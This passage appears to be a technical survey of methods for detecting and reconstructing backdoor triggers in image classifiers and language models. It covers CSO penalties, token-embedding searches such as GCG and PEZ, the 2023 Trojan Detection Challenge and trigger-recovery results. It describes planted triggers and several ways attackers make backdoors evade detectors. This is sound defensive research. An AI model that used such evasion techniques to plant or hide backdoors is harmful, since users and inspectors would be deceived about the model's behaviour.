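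The attacker can lower detection further with little loss of attack success. With 50 wrongly labelled noise-patch images, adding 25 correctly labelled ones lowered detection by the margin search with CSO from 96% to 76%. Adding 150 lowered it to 46%, while the attack success rate fell only from 92% to 89%. Mixed labels were also much more effective at evading detection on other network designs, where CSO raised detection of the mixed-label noise patch from 0% to only 36% on VGG-16 and 20% on the vision transformer.

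The last two columns of the table give the most direct comparison of margins with logits. Both versions flagged 4% of clean models. They performed about equally on several of the ordinary attacks, but the margin did much better on three of the four mixed-label ones, possibly because a logit search still raises the logits of lookalike classes together, as with the plunger and the drumstick, when the penalty covers only some of their shared features. Both versions used the same penalty weight, and the researchers didn't report whether another weight would work better for logits. They also didn't test a logit search without CSO, so these results can't be used to compare the two scores on their own.

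### Choosing the weight, the layer and the images

The penalty weight has a similar effect to the one in the linear example. These results are for the margin search on CIFAR-10 with a noise patch and one source class. A weight of 0 gives the plain search.

| Penalty weight | Wrong labels only | Mixed labels | Clean models flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 66% | 40% | 14% |
| 100 | 70% | 44% | 16% |
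| 200 | 90% | 66% | 10% |
| 400 | 96% | 70% | 4% |
| 600 | 92% | 70% | 4% |
| 800 | 96% | 68% | 10% |

A weight of 100 hardly changed anything, while any weight from 200 to 800 helped considerably. The researchers used 400 on all three datasets. An inspector can't tune the weight this way on a single suspect model, so it helps that a wide range of values works.

The penalty worked better when measured at later layers. At the ninth convolutional layer, the search detected 74% of the ordinary noise patches and 56% of the mixed-label ones, with 12% false alarms. The last convolutional layer gave the results in the row for 400. Early layers respond to edges and textures that many classes share, so they may be worse at distinguishing a class's features from a trigger.

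Unlike MM-BD, CSO needs clean images, but only a few. With one image per class, it wrongly flagged 30% of clean models. With five, it wrongly flagged 8% of them and detected 96% of the ordinary noise patches. It still detected 90% when the researchers mislabelled 30% of the images, and blurring the images or changing their colours made almost no difference. However, the main experiments took their clean images from the training set, which a real inspector would not have.

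### Do triggers and ordinary features separate?

CSO depends on the trigger producing activations unlike those of the target class. *Fast and Lightweight Backdoor Detection via Head Random Probing* cites earlier findings that the shift caused by a trigger tends to be perpendicular to clean features. *Lightweight and Fast Backdoor Model Detection* plotted activations from several CIFAR-10 models and found less consistent results. Images with a blended trigger formed a separate group in a ResNet-18 but not in a GoogleNet, so the separation depends on the network design as well as the trigger.

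Yang, Miller and Kesidis measured the overlap directly, with the same rectified cosine that the penalty uses. The table shows the similarity late in the network between three kinds of image and clean images of the target class.

| Trigger | Source images without the trigger | Source images with the trigger | Other clean target images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise patch | 0.39 | 0.32 | 0.56 |
| Chessboard | 0.31 | 0.29 | 0.50 |
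| One pixel | 0.29 | 0.27 | 0.71 |
| Blended patch | 0.28 | 0.21 | 0.52 |
| Warping | 0.34 | 0.33 | 0.61 |
| Clean-label | 0.29 | 0.22 | 0.77 |
| Image-specific | 0.24 | 0.58 | 0.74 |
| Coarser colours | 0.26 | 0.63 | 0.73 |

For the first six triggers, adding the trigger changes the network's output without making the image more similar to the target class. The last two move the image substantially towards the target class's ordinary features, so CSO's penalty should suppress part of the backdoor too. This may explain why coarser colours remained hard to detect, but it can't be the whole explanation, since CSO detected 84% of image-specific triggers with nine source classes.

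The researchers also built an attack to exploit this weakness, with "dog" as the target class and pieces of a dog's face as the trigger. They blended a different random piece into each poisoned image. At the strongest blend, triggered images had a similarity of 0.64 to clean dog images, compared with 0.67 among the clean dog images. CSO still detected 90% of the backdoors at that strength, and between 96% and 100% at weaker blends.

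This result is surprisingly good, perhaps better than the theory predicts. If the trigger consists of dog features and the penalty removes dog features, the search should find little. The penalty may not remove all of them, or the repeated face may have created a response that ordinary dogs don't cause. The paper gives no figures for the plain margin search on these models, so CSO's contribution is unknown.

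Attackers who control training can make backdoors harder to detect. One existing attack makes the network's activations for triggered and clean images indistinguishable. The plain margin search detected none of ten such models, and CSO raised the detection rate to 40%. On another attack, which disguises poisoned activations and spreads them out, CSO raised the rate from 4% to 60%.

Natural backdoors are a further difficulty. *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (2023) gives the example of ImageNet's "tennis ball" class, which an attacker can exploit with a small change to an image. CSO should reduce false alarms from such a class, because clean photographs of tennis balls contain the feature responsible. But if a class has a natural weakness that none of the inspector's clean images show, the penalty won't suppress it, and the inspector may still get a false alarm. An attacker can also choose a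 trigger that is a plausible feature already present, though rare, in the data. If the inspector's clean images of the target class include that feature, CSO will treat the trigger as ordinary and suppress it.

### Finding a class that nobody declared

The penalty can also help find hidden behaviour that has no trigger. *A Novel Latent-Class Attack and Its Detection by Class Subspace Orthogonalization* (Yang, Miller and Kesidis, 2026) considers an attacker who adds images of an undeclared class to the training data and labels them as a known class. For example, a system that sorts vehicles into friend and foe might learn to accept an unfamiliar enemy vehicle as a friend. Tests on the known classes wouldn't reveal this, because none of the test images show that vehicle.

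Here the search must avoid the features of every known class, since the undeclared class should resemble none of them. It minimises

$$C(x) + \beta H(x),$$

where $C$ is the average similarity to all the known classes and $H$ is the entropy of the predicted probabilities, which is low when the network is confident. The inspector runs the search from 64 random starts, keeps the images that the network classifies confidently, and picks the one with the lowest similarity. If that similarity is unusually low, the inspector flags the model and names the predicted class as the target.

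To test this, Yang and colleagues took ten-class datasets and relabelled all the images of one class as another (the target), leaving nine declared classes. They did this for all 90 ordered pairs of classes. On CIFAR-10, the resulting models assigned 93.4% of new images from the undeclared class to the target. The new search had an AUC of 0.89, compared with 0.58 for MM-BD and 0.60 for Neural Cleanse. On ten TinyImageNet classes, the AUCs were 0.77, 0.60 and 0.36, respectively.

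Some of the images from the search even suggested what the undeclared class was. The researchers produced these images by adjusting wave patterns instead of single pixels, a method also used in feature visualization. Models trained on mislabelled airplanes often produced cross-shaped figures with something like a body and wings, and those trained on mislabelled ships produced triangular sails. But these attacks were large, since relabelling a whole CIFAR-10 class affects a tenth of the training images, a hundred times the share needed for the noise patch.

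## Searching over token embeddings

Gradient ascent changes an input by small amounts, which isn't possible with text. A language model receives each token as a whole number, the token's position in the vocabulary, and uses it to look up the token's embedding. The score has a gradient with respect to the embedding, but not with respect to the token's number. Tokens 2,126 and 2,127 may have nothing in common, so there is no meaningful rate at which the score changes as the number rises.

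Trying every phrase isn't practical either. Li and colleagues point out that a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens allows more than 3 quadrillion three-token phrases. Using only the roughly 58,000 English tokens still leaves 200 trillion. Checking all of those at a thousand phrases per second would take more than 6,000 years, and the inspector would have to test each phrase on several reviews.

Most searches therefore use the gradient at the embeddings. The difficulty is getting back from a good vector to a token.

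### A peak between the tokens

Suppose each embedding has two numbers and the vocabulary has three tokens: A at (1, 0), B at (0, 1) and C at (−1, 0). The score at a point $(x, y)$ is $4xy$, and the search must stay within a circle of radius 1 around the origin. Gradient ascent can reach (0.71, 0.71), where the score is about 2, but all three tokens score 0, including A and B, which are tied as the nearest to that point.

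The same thing happens in real models. *PICCOLO*, by Liu, Shen and colleagues, describes a method for finding backdoors in text classifiers and examines a model with the planted trigger word "immensity". A search over embeddings found a vector that changed the model's answer on all 20 test sentences, but the word nearest to that vector, "lankan", had a success rate of only 25%.

In *Constrained Optimization with Dynamic Bound-scaling for Effective NLP Backdoor Defense*, Shen, Liu and colleagues (2022) explain why such vectors exist. During training, a model receives only the embeddings of real tokens, so it doesn't learn how to respond to the rest of the embedding space. The researchers also found that, in a backdoored model, a large region around the trigger's embedding worked about as well as the trigger itself, so a search can end there without identifying the trigger.

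### Free vectors

The most direct method adds $k$ free vectors to the embeddings of each review and adjusts them to raise the average margin of the suspected target class $t$:

$$\max_{v_1,\dots,v_k}\ \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} m_t\big(e(x_i),\,v_1,\dots,v_k\big).$$

Here $e(x_i)$ is the embeddings of review $i$. The search takes the gradient with respect to the vectors $v_1,\dots,v_k$ and returns those vectors, not text. People call such vectors soft prompts when they use them to adapt a model to a new task.

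The method fails when the inspector wants words. *Hard Prompts Made Easy* (Wen, Jain and colleagues, 2023) cites earlier work in which replacing each vector of a well-trained soft prompt with the nearest token badly reduced its performance. An inspector who only wants to compare classes can skip that replacement and use the margins directly, although a high margin may then come from a vector that no text can produce.

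### Weighted mixtures of tokens

A search can stay closer to real text by allowing only weighted averages of token embeddings. If $e(c_j)$ is the embedding of token $c_j$, each position in the candidate phrase holds

$$\sum_j \alpha_j\, e(c_j), \qquad \alpha_j = \frac{e^{w_j/\lambda}}{\sum_k e^{w_k/\lambda}}.$$

The weights $\alpha_j$ are positive and add up to 1. The search follows the gradient with respect to the numbers $w_j$. For BERT, a language model often used for classification, there are 30,522 of these per position. The mixture is a real token only if one weight is 1 and the others are 0. In the toy example, the best mixture is half A and half B, which scores 1. This is less misleading than the free vector's score of 2, but the tokens themselves still score 0.

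*Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks against Text Transformers* (Guo, Sablayrolles and colleagues, 2021) treats the weights as probabilities. Its method, GBDA, adds random noise to the numbers $w_j$ at each step, so that the mixtures vary much as randomly drawn tokens would. It minimises a loss based on the logit margin, with penalties for text that is unnatural or too far from the original in meaning. The result is a table of probabilities, one row per position, from which the program draws complete texts until one works. Some draws fail even after a successful search, because the search optimises blends of tokens but the drawn texts contain single tokens.

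DBS, the method of Shen and colleagues, deals with this problem by lowering the temperature $\lambda$. Suppose the weights of A and B are 0.6 and 0.4 at a temperature of 1. They become 0.69 and 0.31 at 0.5, and about 0.98 and 0.02 at 0.1. The toy score falls from 0.96 to 0.85 and then to 0.07, so the apparent success disappears as the mixture approaches a real token.

Starting at a low temperature works poorly because the score then has many steep peaks and the search gets stuck on a poor one. DBS starts at a high temperature and lowers it only once the loss is small. If the loss doesn't become small again at the lower temperature, DBS adds randomness and, if that fails, returns to a higher temperature. DBS can detect a poor peak because the planted trigger should have a very small loss at every temperature.

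A phrase with a small loss need not be the planted trigger. DBS decides whether a model has a backdoor by comparing the smallest loss it finds with a threshold learned from other models, which an inspector may not have. On more than 1,700 models, about half of them backdoored, DBS was up to 12.2% more accurate than the best of four older methods. Retraining backdoored models with the phrases it found lowered the attack success rate from 98.7% to 5.8%.

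PICCOLO mixes whole words instead of tokens. Many words consist of several tokens, and a search that treats each position separately can combine pieces that don't form a word. PICCOLO gives every word in its vocabulary a weight and uses matrix multiplication to turn these weights into token embeddings, so the gradient reaches the weights. It returns a list of words likely to be in the trigger. These words may not set off the backdoor by themselves, so PICCOLO then tests whether the model is unusually sensitive to them.

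Across 3,839 models, PICCOLO had an AUC of about 0.9, compared with 0.70 for a version of GBDA that Liu and colleagues adapted to look for backdoors. Because PICCOLO looks for suspicious words instead of an exact phrase, it also detected backdoors whose trigger is a sentence structure or a style of paraphrasing, but the inspector doesn't learn what the trigger was.

### Moving to the nearest token

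Another approach replaces each vector with the nearest token during the search as well as at the end. If the program does this after every step, small steps have no effect. In the toy example, the gradient at A is (0, 4), so a step size of 0.1 moves the vector to (1, 0.4). A is still the nearest token, so the program moves the vector back to A and repeats the same step forever.

Wen and colleagues' PEZ method avoids this by keeping the free vector as well as its nearest token. It computes the gradient at the token but applies it to the free vector. Starting from A, the free vector moves to (1, 0.4), (1, 0.8) and then (1, 1.2), where B becomes the nearest token. Researchers use the same technique to train networks with rounded weights, so that small changes add up.

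PEZ returns real tokens, so text can reach the score it reports. However, the gradient at one token describes only how the score changes nearby, and may be a poor guide to tokens further away. In the toy example, the gradient at B leads back to A, and the search alternates between the two, which both score 0.

### Ranking token swaps

The last family never leaves real text. It uses the gradient only to choose which replacements to try. If $e_i$ is the current embedding at position $i$, the estimated gain from replacing it with $e'$ is

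$$(e' - e_i)\cdot\nabla_{e_i} s.$$

The estimated gain from replacing A with B is (−1, 1) · (0, 4) = 4, but the actual gain is 0. The program therefore runs the swaps with the highest estimates through the model and compares their actual scores. HotFlip (2018) introduced this kind of estimate, and *Trojan Detection in Large Language Models* (Maloyan, Verma and colleagues, 2024) describes three later methods that build on it.

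Universal Adversarial Triggers (UAT) looks for one phrase that works on many inputs. It starts with a repeated filler word such as "the", then replaces the tokens one at a time, using the gradient averaged over a batch of examples. It can also keep several promising phrases at each step, in case the best early choice turns out badly.

ARCA also works through the positions in order. Because the gradient at a single token can be misleading, ARCA ranks candidate tokens by averaging the gradients at several random replacements for that position, then computes the exact objective for the highest-ranked ones. It can search for the prompt and the output at the same time.

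Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG) ranks token replacements at every position at once. It then tests a random selection of the top-ranked ones and makes the swap with the highest actual score. This worked substantially better than choosing the position in advance.

All three methods check the score of the tokens they return by running the model on them. They can still miss a good phrase if the estimate leaves the right token off the shortlist, or if two tokens have to change together before the score rises. They also take a lot of compute. A search of 700 steps with 700 candidates each, as in one later comparison, needs about 490,000 forward passes.

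### The 2023 Trojan Detection Challenge

The Trojan Detection Challenge, a competition at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, tested whether such methods could find planted triggers. The organisers used two sizes of Pythia, an openly available language model, with 1.4 and 6.9 billion weights. They trained each model to produce 100 unwanted texts, with ten triggers for each text. Each trigger was a complete prompt, not a phrase added to another text.

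Competitors received all 100 target texts, the triggers for 20 of them, and the model from before the tampering. They had to find the triggers for the other 80. According to CodaLab's *Trojan Detection Challenge 2023* (2023), the final phase lasted from 1 to 7 November and allowed five submissions.

The organisers gave each entry two scores from 0 to 1 and ranked entries by the average. The forcing score, officially the reverse-engineered attack success rate, measured how closely the model's output for a submitted prompt matched the target text. Recall measured how closely the submitted prompts matched the planted triggers. Both scores gave partial credit for shared sequences of words. Maloyan and colleagues report these results for the smaller model.

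| Method | Recall | Forcing score |
|---|---|---|
| PEZ | 0.105 | 0.052 |
| GBDA | 0.116 | 0.056 |
| UAT | 0.131 | 0.030 |
| GCG, published code | 0.109 | 0.068 |
| ARCA, published code | 0.077 | 0.358 |
| GCG, winning team | 0.167 | 0.987 |

The winning team could force almost every target text, but its recall was no better than chance. Random sentences in the style of the known triggers would have a recall between 0.14 and 0.17, because they share a few words with the real triggers by chance. A team that forced every target but recovered no triggers would have averaged about 0.57 across the two measures, close to the winners' 0.577.

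The two GCG rows also show how much the details of a search matter. In *Takeaways from the NeurIPS 2023 Trojan Detection Competition*, Straznickas, Thompson and Sklar (2024) describe the changes that won them the smaller-model category. The usual objective sums the log-probabilities of all the target tokens. But if the model generates one wrong token, everything after it can go wrong, so they gave more weight to the least likely token. They also tuned the settings, which cut the average time per target from 120 seconds to 17.

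The team found by accident that a known trigger was a good starting point for searches for other targets, even unrelated ones. Some of these searches needed only one to three steps. The planted behaviours seem to be connected inside the model, which might be useful for detection, but the team didn't work out how.

The standard methods' low scores may not generalise to other backdoored models, because the organisers trained these models to resist searches such as PEZ and GCG.

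### Why the winning search missed the triggers

Maloyan (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models*, attributes the gap between forcing and recall to the enormous number of possible triggers, and suggests that it may widen in larger models. A test by Straznickas and colleagues points to a different cause. They started GCG at known triggers and checked whether it stayed there. It stayed at about 33% of them in the final model and 5.5% in an earlier development model. From the rest, it moved to a nearby prompt that made the target text more likely.

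More computing time won't fix a search that moves away from the right answer even when it starts there. The planted trigger wasn't the highest-scoring prompt. Competitors tried other objectives meant to favour the planted triggers, but none worked.

This is a problem for detectors that expect a trigger to produce an unusually strong response, but the challenge differed from the film-review example in two ways. Each model had 1,000 triggers instead of one, and each trigger was the entire prompt, so a submitted string only had to work by itself. In the film-review example, a phrase must turn many different negative reviews positive, a stricter requirement that should rule out some accidental solutions.

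Competitors also had information that an ordinary inspector lacks, including the exact target texts. But Straznickas and colleagues think that detecting whether someone has tampered with a model is probably much easier than recovering the trigger. The challenge didn't test detection, since everyone knew the models had backdoors.

### Recovering an exact input

In *GPT, But Backwards*, Skapars, Manino and colleagues (2025) recovered exact inputs much more successfully, using more information about the output. Their method, SODA, searches over weighted mixtures at a temperature of 0.05. In the main experiments, it shrinks the numbers that determine the weights by 10% at each step, clears the optimiser's record of past gradients every 50 steps, and restarts from random values every 1,500 steps. At each step, it also takes the highest-weighted token at every position and checks whether the resulting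 text gives the required output.

The main test used 10,000 random inputs of one to ten tokens and a small model trained on children's stories. In one version, the methods received the model's logits for all 50,257 possible next tokens. In the other, they received only 25 tokens of output text.

| Inputs recovered exactly | From the logits for one token | From 25 tokens of text |
|---|---|---|
| SODA | 79.5% | 3.6% |
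| PEZ | 14.1% | 0.9% |
| GCG | 11.8% | 1.7% |
| ARCA | 10.1% | 1.6% |

SODA's advantage depends on the shrinking, the resets and a small change to the optimiser. Without them, it recovered 23.4% of inputs from the logits, about the same as the 24.6% recovered by a search over free vectors, so using mixtures alone doesn't explain the advantage. SODA's recovery rate also fell sharply with input length, from 98.5% for five-token inputs to 13.6% for ten-token ones. On Qwen-2.5-3B, a model with 3 billion weights, the rate fell from 42.4% to 0%.

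Skapars and colleagues also tried SODA on a development model from the 2023 challenge and recovered six planted triggers exactly, each in under 1,000 steps. This is an advance on the competition, where nobody identified the planted triggers, but the task was different because SODA was given the logits that the triggers had produced. An inspector can't obtain those without already having the trigger. The method would be more useful after an incident, if someone had recorded a suspicious output and its probabilities.

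A string can produce the target output without being the original input. For inputs of up to three tokens, this was true of 98.2% of the strings SODA found when it had to match only one token of output text. The share fell to 48.8% with ten output tokens, 15.0% with 25, and zero with 50. Adding the top logit for each of two output tokens also eliminated these errors.

A classifier usually outputs a single token, such as "positive", which gives the search very little information about which input caused it. Testing the same phrase on many reviews adds some information, though the experiments don't show how much.

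### Working phrases in clean models

Strings that nobody planted can also change a clean language model's output. GBDA reduced the accuracy of a BERT classifier trained normally on IMDb reviews from 93.0% to 3.0% by making small changes to each review. The changes differed between reviews, so they weren't triggers in the usual sense, but UAT finds single phrases that work on many inputs, also without needing a backdoor.

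Finding a working phrase is therefore evidence of a backdoor only to the extent that such phrases are harder to find in clean models. Suppose that 1% of models have a backdoor, as in the earlier example, and that a search finds a working phrase in every backdoored model and in 90% of clean ones. Finding a phrase then raises the probability of a backdoor from 1% to only about 1.1%. A stronger search can weaken the evidence further by finding working phrases in more of the clean models.

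In *Trojan Detection Through Pattern Recognition for Large Language Models*, Bhasin, Yudin and colleagues (2025) add a separate verification stage for this reason, and they consider it critical. After finding candidate triggers, they reword the prompts without changing the meaning and apply special perturbations to distinguish planted triggers from other strings with similar effects.

A search may also find ordinary praise, such as "magnificent", instead of the planted phrase. Li and colleagues argue that an inspector must exclude such words, and that earlier methods for reconstructing triggers in language models did not exclude them and had not been shown to recover the planted phrase. Most subjects have no complete list of such words, so Li and colleagues use class subspace orthogonalization to penalise them instead.

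## Margin searches on language models used as classifiers

A search that only maximises the margin on a film-review classifier tends to return words of praise, whether or not anyone has planted a trigger. A group at Penn State University that includes the inventors of class subspace orthogonalization (CSO) has worked on this problem in three papers: *Inverting Trojans in LLMs* (September 2025), *CSO-LLM* (June 2026) and a study of triggers that lengthen a model's answers (October 2026).

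### How praise hides the trigger

In *CSO-LLM*, Li and colleagues score a candidate phrase $z$ for a suspected target class $t$ by its average margin on clean examples of the other classes:

$$\bar m_t(z) = \operatorname*{mean}_{x}\,\big[p_t(x,z)-p_{y(x)}(x,z)\big].$$

The mean covers a small set of clean examples $x$ from every class except $t$, and $y(x)$ is the correct class of $x$. The prompt consists of a review $x$, a question about its sentiment and the phrase $z$, and $p_t(x,z)$ is the probability that the model answers $t$. The margin in MM-BD uses logits instead of probabilities, and it subtracts the largest logit among the other classes instead of the value for the correct class.

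Li and colleagues computed this margin for each of about 30,000 tokens on the film-review model with the trigger "Tell me seriously." The word "Effective" had the highest average margin for the class "positive", at −0.241. Even this margin is negative because, on average, a single word didn't outweigh the rest of a hostile review. The trigger word "seriously" ranked 830th, at −0.798, so a search that builds phrases from the best 20 or even 500 words would discard it at the first step.

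The margins also did not reveal that the model had a backdoor. The best word for "negative" was "bland", with a margin of −0.064, so an inspector who picked the class with the larger margin would have named the wrong target. In the clean copy, the best words were "loves" and "awful", and the gap between the two classes was slightly larger than in the backdoored copy.

Searching three-word phrases didn't help detect the backdoor. The best phrase had a margin of 0.9990 in the backdoored model and 0.9967 in the clean one. The planted phrase reached 0.9883 and ranked 1,892nd. All these values are close to the maximum of 1, where probability margins flatten out. Logit margins would spread them further apart but wouldn't change the order of the phrases on any single review.

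A blacklist of words typical of the target class could help, but if the inspector uses the suspect model to choose those words, the backdoor affects the list too. Given only the trigger word "seriously", the backdoored model assigned "positive" a probability of at least 0.98, so blacklisting every word above a probability threshold would probably remove the trigger from the search.

In *Inverting Trojans in LLMs*, Li and colleagues had avoided this by scoring tokens with Flan-T5 before fine-tuning, when it couldn't yet have the backdoor. They removed every token that the model classified as "positive" with a probability above 0.8 or "negative" with a probability above 0.65, about 3,000 for each class. Some words of praise remained, including foreign ones such as the Romanian "sănătos" (healthy), so they also penalised phrases whose activations resembled those of clean target-class reviews.

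With both measures, "seriously" ranked between second and fifth in all five backdoored models the researchers tested. They published rankings of three-word phrases for two models, and "Tell me seriously" came first in one and second in the other. The detection statistics separated these five models from five clean ones, but the researchers had not set a threshold beforehand.

### Why the penalty starts from the source class

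The first penalty compared the activations for a candidate phrase on its own, without a review, to those for reviews of the target class. A backdoor, however, works by changing how the model treats a review. *CSO-LLM* therefore measures the change that the phrase causes when it is added to a review, and drops the explicit blacklist. If $a(x)$ is the activations of a chosen layer at the last token of the prompt, the new penalty is

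$$C_t(z)=\operatorname*{mean}_{x,\,x'}\,\cos\big(a(x,z)-a(x),\ a(x')-a(x)\big).$$

This mean covers every pair of a clean review $x$ from another class and a clean review $x'$ from class $t$. The first difference is the change caused by the phrase. The second is the change that would turn the activations for $x$ into those for $x'$. Praise should move the activations in roughly that direction, while an innocuous trigger should change the model's answer without moving them that way.

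Li and colleagues also tried comparing the phrase's effect with $a(x')$ itself instead of $a(x')-a(x)$, but this can make the penalty suppress the trigger instead of words of praise. Suppose a layer has two activations. The first is 10 for every review, and the second is −1 for negative reviews and 1 for positive ones. A word of praise adds 1 to the second activation, and the trigger adds 1 to the first. The vector for a positive review is (10, 1), which has a cosine of only 0.10 with the effect of the praise but 0.995 with the effect of the trigger. The difference between the classes is (0, 2), which has a cosine of 1 with the effect of the praise and 0 with that of the trigger.

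The full objective is the margin minus the weighted penalty, $\bar m_t(z)-\lambda C_t(z)$. With $\lambda=50$, this objective changed the ranking in the film-review model as follows.

| Word | Average margin | Penalty | Rank by margin | Rank with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effective | −0.241 | 0.327 | 1 | 2,354 |
| MUST | −0.422 | 0.213 | 5 | 724 |
| infectious | −0.437 | 0.238 | 7 | 554 |
| proficient | −0.492 | 0.251 | 10 | 1,360 |
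| seriously | −0.798 | 0.100 | 830 | 2 |

The penalty accounts for nearly all of this. "Effective" scores −0.241 − 50 × 0.327 = −16.6 and "seriously" scores −5.8, so the difference of about 0.6 between their margins has little effect. At this stage, the search mostly finds words with an unusual effect on the activations, whether or not they change the model's answer much. The published figures also contain some error, since "infectious" has a worse total than "MUST" but a better rank. Neither problem changes the main result, that "seriously" moved into the range a search can keep.

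For the full phrase "Tell me seriously", the most common cosine was slightly below 0. The image version of CSO treats negative cosines as 0, and removing that rule made the image version much less sensitive. The text version lacks this rule, so it rewards phrases that move the activations away from the target class. *Inverting Trojans in LLMs* listed penalizing only positive cosines as future work, but *CSO-LLM* doesn't report a test of it.

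### Searching over words and over vectors

Li and colleagues maximise this objective in two ways. One is a discrete search that doesn't use gradients. It scores every token and keeps the best 20, then extends each of these with every token in the vocabulary, trying different orders, and again keeps the best 20. It stops when another token improves the objective by less than 5%. The search produces a list of phrases made of real tokens, so it can recover the trigger.

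The continuous search uses gradient ascent on the objective, implemented as gradient descent on its negative. It appends one free vector, initially zero, to the embeddings of every prompt and adjusts it for 200 steps. It then fixes that vector and adds another, with the same stopping rule. The inspector learns only the margin that each class can reach, not a phrase.

Both searches leave the penalty out of the detection statistic. The discrete search averages the margins of its five best phrases for each class, and the continuous search uses the margin of its final vectors. With at least five classes, the inspector applies the same kind of outlier test as MM-BD. With fewer, the inspector flags the model if the largest margin exceeds 0.9.

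For Qwen3-0.6B on the two-class film reviews, the continuous search took 20 minutes on one A100 graphics card and the discrete search took 1,400 minutes, or about 23 hours. DBS took 8 minutes and PICCOLO took 60. In the discrete search, finding a three-token phrase takes about 1 + 20 × (2 + 3) = 101 times as long as scoring every token once. The program repeats this for each class, so a seven-class task would take three and a half times as long as a two-class task, or more than three days for the same model.

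### Tuning with a trigger planted on purpose

The inspector has to choose a layer and a penalty weight without knowing whether the suspect model has a backdoor. Li and colleagues do this by planting a backdoor of their own in copies of the model:

1. Make ten copies and fine-tune each on a random part of the clean examples.
2. Make ten more and plant a backdoor in each with the meaningless trigger "nb cf" and a randomly chosen target class.
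3. In the copies with the planted trigger, compute the cosines from the penalty at every layer, and choose the layer where their most common value is lowest.
4. Run the continuous search on all 20 copies with several penalty weights, and choose the weight that detects the most planted backdoors while flagging fewer than 10% of the other copies.

This procedure selected layer 18 of 28 for Qwen3-0.6B, layer 22 of 36 for Qwen3-4B and a weight of 30 in the main experiments. It replaces the collection of known clean and backdoored models that other detectors need, so it is much more practical for an inspector with a single model.

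This procedure has a weakness if the suspect model really has a backdoor. The ten copies without "nb cf" probably still have the original backdoor, since light fine-tuning on clean examples may not remove it. If the detector finds that backdoor, the procedure counts a false alarm and may choose a weight with which the detector no longer finds it. The good results below suggest that this didn't happen often, but the paper doesn't examine it.

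The tuning also adds computing time. If each continuous search takes 20 minutes, testing one weight on 20 copies takes nearly seven hours, and the published times evidently leave this out. Li and colleagues support the threshold of 0.9 for two-class tasks with a plot of ten clean and ten backdoored models, which an inspector wouldn't have, rather than deriving it from this procedure.

### Detection and recovery

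The main experiments cover four models (Flan-T5-small, Flan-T5-large, Qwen3-0.6B and Qwen3-4B) and two tasks. The tasks are sorting film-review sentences from SST-2 into two classes and sorting questions from Yahoo! Answers into seven topics. The triggers are "Tell me seriously" and the rare token "mb". Each attack setting has ten backdoored models, and each combination of model and task has ten clean ones.

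The table gives the results for Qwen3-4B on the seven topics, where the backdoors worked at least 97.9% of the time. Each entry is a number of models out of ten, and a detection counts only if the method also identifies the right target class.

| Method | Phrase, clean-label | Phrase, dirty-label | "mb", clean-label | "mb", dirty-label | Clean models flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CSO, discrete | 10 | 9 | 9 | 10 | 1 |
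| CSO, continuous | 8 | 8 | 10 | 9 | 2 |
| Penalty without the source class | 3 | 3 | 8 | 9 | 5 |
| Margin only | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| PICCOLO | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| DBS | 2 | 5 | 3 | 5 | 9 |
| CLIBE | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 10 |

Without a penalty, the margin search flagged every clean model and never identified the right target class in a backdoored one. MM-BD had worked reasonably well on images with a plain margin. In text, a search can combine words typical of any class until the margin is close to 1, so the margins may reflect the vocabulary more than the backdoor.

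The choice of direction matters. The penalty without the source class found most of the "mb" backdoors, but it missed 14 of the 20 that used the phrase and flagged half the clean models.

Totals across all eight combinations of model and task give a more reliable estimate than any single group of ten models. The discrete search detected 448 of 480 backdoored models (93%) and flagged 5 of 80 clean ones. The continuous search detected 412 backdoored models (86%) and flagged 10 clean ones. The margin search alone detected 14 backdoored models and flagged 76 clean ones.

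Li and colleagues suspect that the continuous search does slightly worse because nothing keeps its vectors close to real token embeddings. Free vectors can easily raise a score, so 10 false alarms among 80 clean models is a fairly good result. The penalty seems to prevent most spurious solutions.

The continuous search has a smaller advantage over older detectors on the two-class task. On SST-2, it and PICCOLO each detected 71 of 80 backdoored Qwen3-0.6B models. PICCOLO raised no false alarms, and the continuous search raised one. On the seven-topic task, PICCOLO detected only 16 of 80 backdoored Qwen3-0.6B models.

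Li and colleagues themselves adapted the older methods to these models. DBS needs a threshold learned from other models, and they kept the original settings except for the number of steps. An unsuitable threshold might explain some of DBS's false alarms.

The measure of trigger recovery was the number of trigger tokens that appeared in the best phrase for each of the ten backdoored models. These are the results for Qwen3-4B on the seven topics.

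| Method | Phrase, clean-label | Phrase, dirty-label | "mb", clean-label | "mb", dirty-label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CSO, discrete | 25 of 30 | 30 of 30 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Penalty without the source class | 12 of 30 | 10 of 30 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Margin only | 5 of 30 | 8 of 30 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| UAT | 8 of 30 | 0 of 30 | 9 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| DBS | 0 of 30 | 1 of 30 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |

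The margin search recovered "mb" from all 20 models even though it had not identified the target class in any of them. The recovery scores must therefore come from searches run on the true target class. An inspector who doesn't know the target class would have to identify it first.

In the other combinations of model and task, CSO recovered between 22 and 30 of the phrase's 30 tokens. Some of these figures need checking because rows are repeated, probably through a copying error. The rows for CSO, the margin search and the penalty without the source class are identical for Qwen3-4B on both tasks, and the last two of these rows appear again for Flan-T5-small on the seven topics.

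### Triggers made of praise, and other limits

CSO assumes that the attacker avoids words typical of the target class. Li and colleagues tested triggers that break this assumption by planting backdoors in Qwen3-0.6B with "magnificent" as the trigger and "positive" as the target class. The discrete search detected all ten backdoored models and the continuous search detected eight. When the trigger was "fabulous magnificent", neither search detected any, although the backdoor worked every time. The image version of CSO had found 90% of backdoors even when the target class was "dog" and the triggers were pieces of dogs' faces.

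They argue that such a backdoor is easy to notice in use. When they tried 20 other positive words on the "fabulous magnificent" models, the median word worked on 42% of negative reviews and the best on 73%. On models with the neutral phrase, the median was 13%. A filter named ONION, which removes words that make a text less predictable, also deleted both trigger words and lowered ordinary accuracy by only 4%. But these checks happen once the model is in use, so the attacker would already have passed the inspection that CSO is meant to provide.

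The tests are also narrow. The models answer with a single token from a fixed list, the largest has 4 billion weights, and the triggers are mostly one or two tokens long and never longer than three. The search puts its candidates at the position in the prompt where the attacker put the trigger. For the Qwen models, it considers only about 58,000 English tokens, on the grounds that foreign characters would stand out in an English text. All the results come from the group that invented the method.

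### When the backdoor makes answers longer

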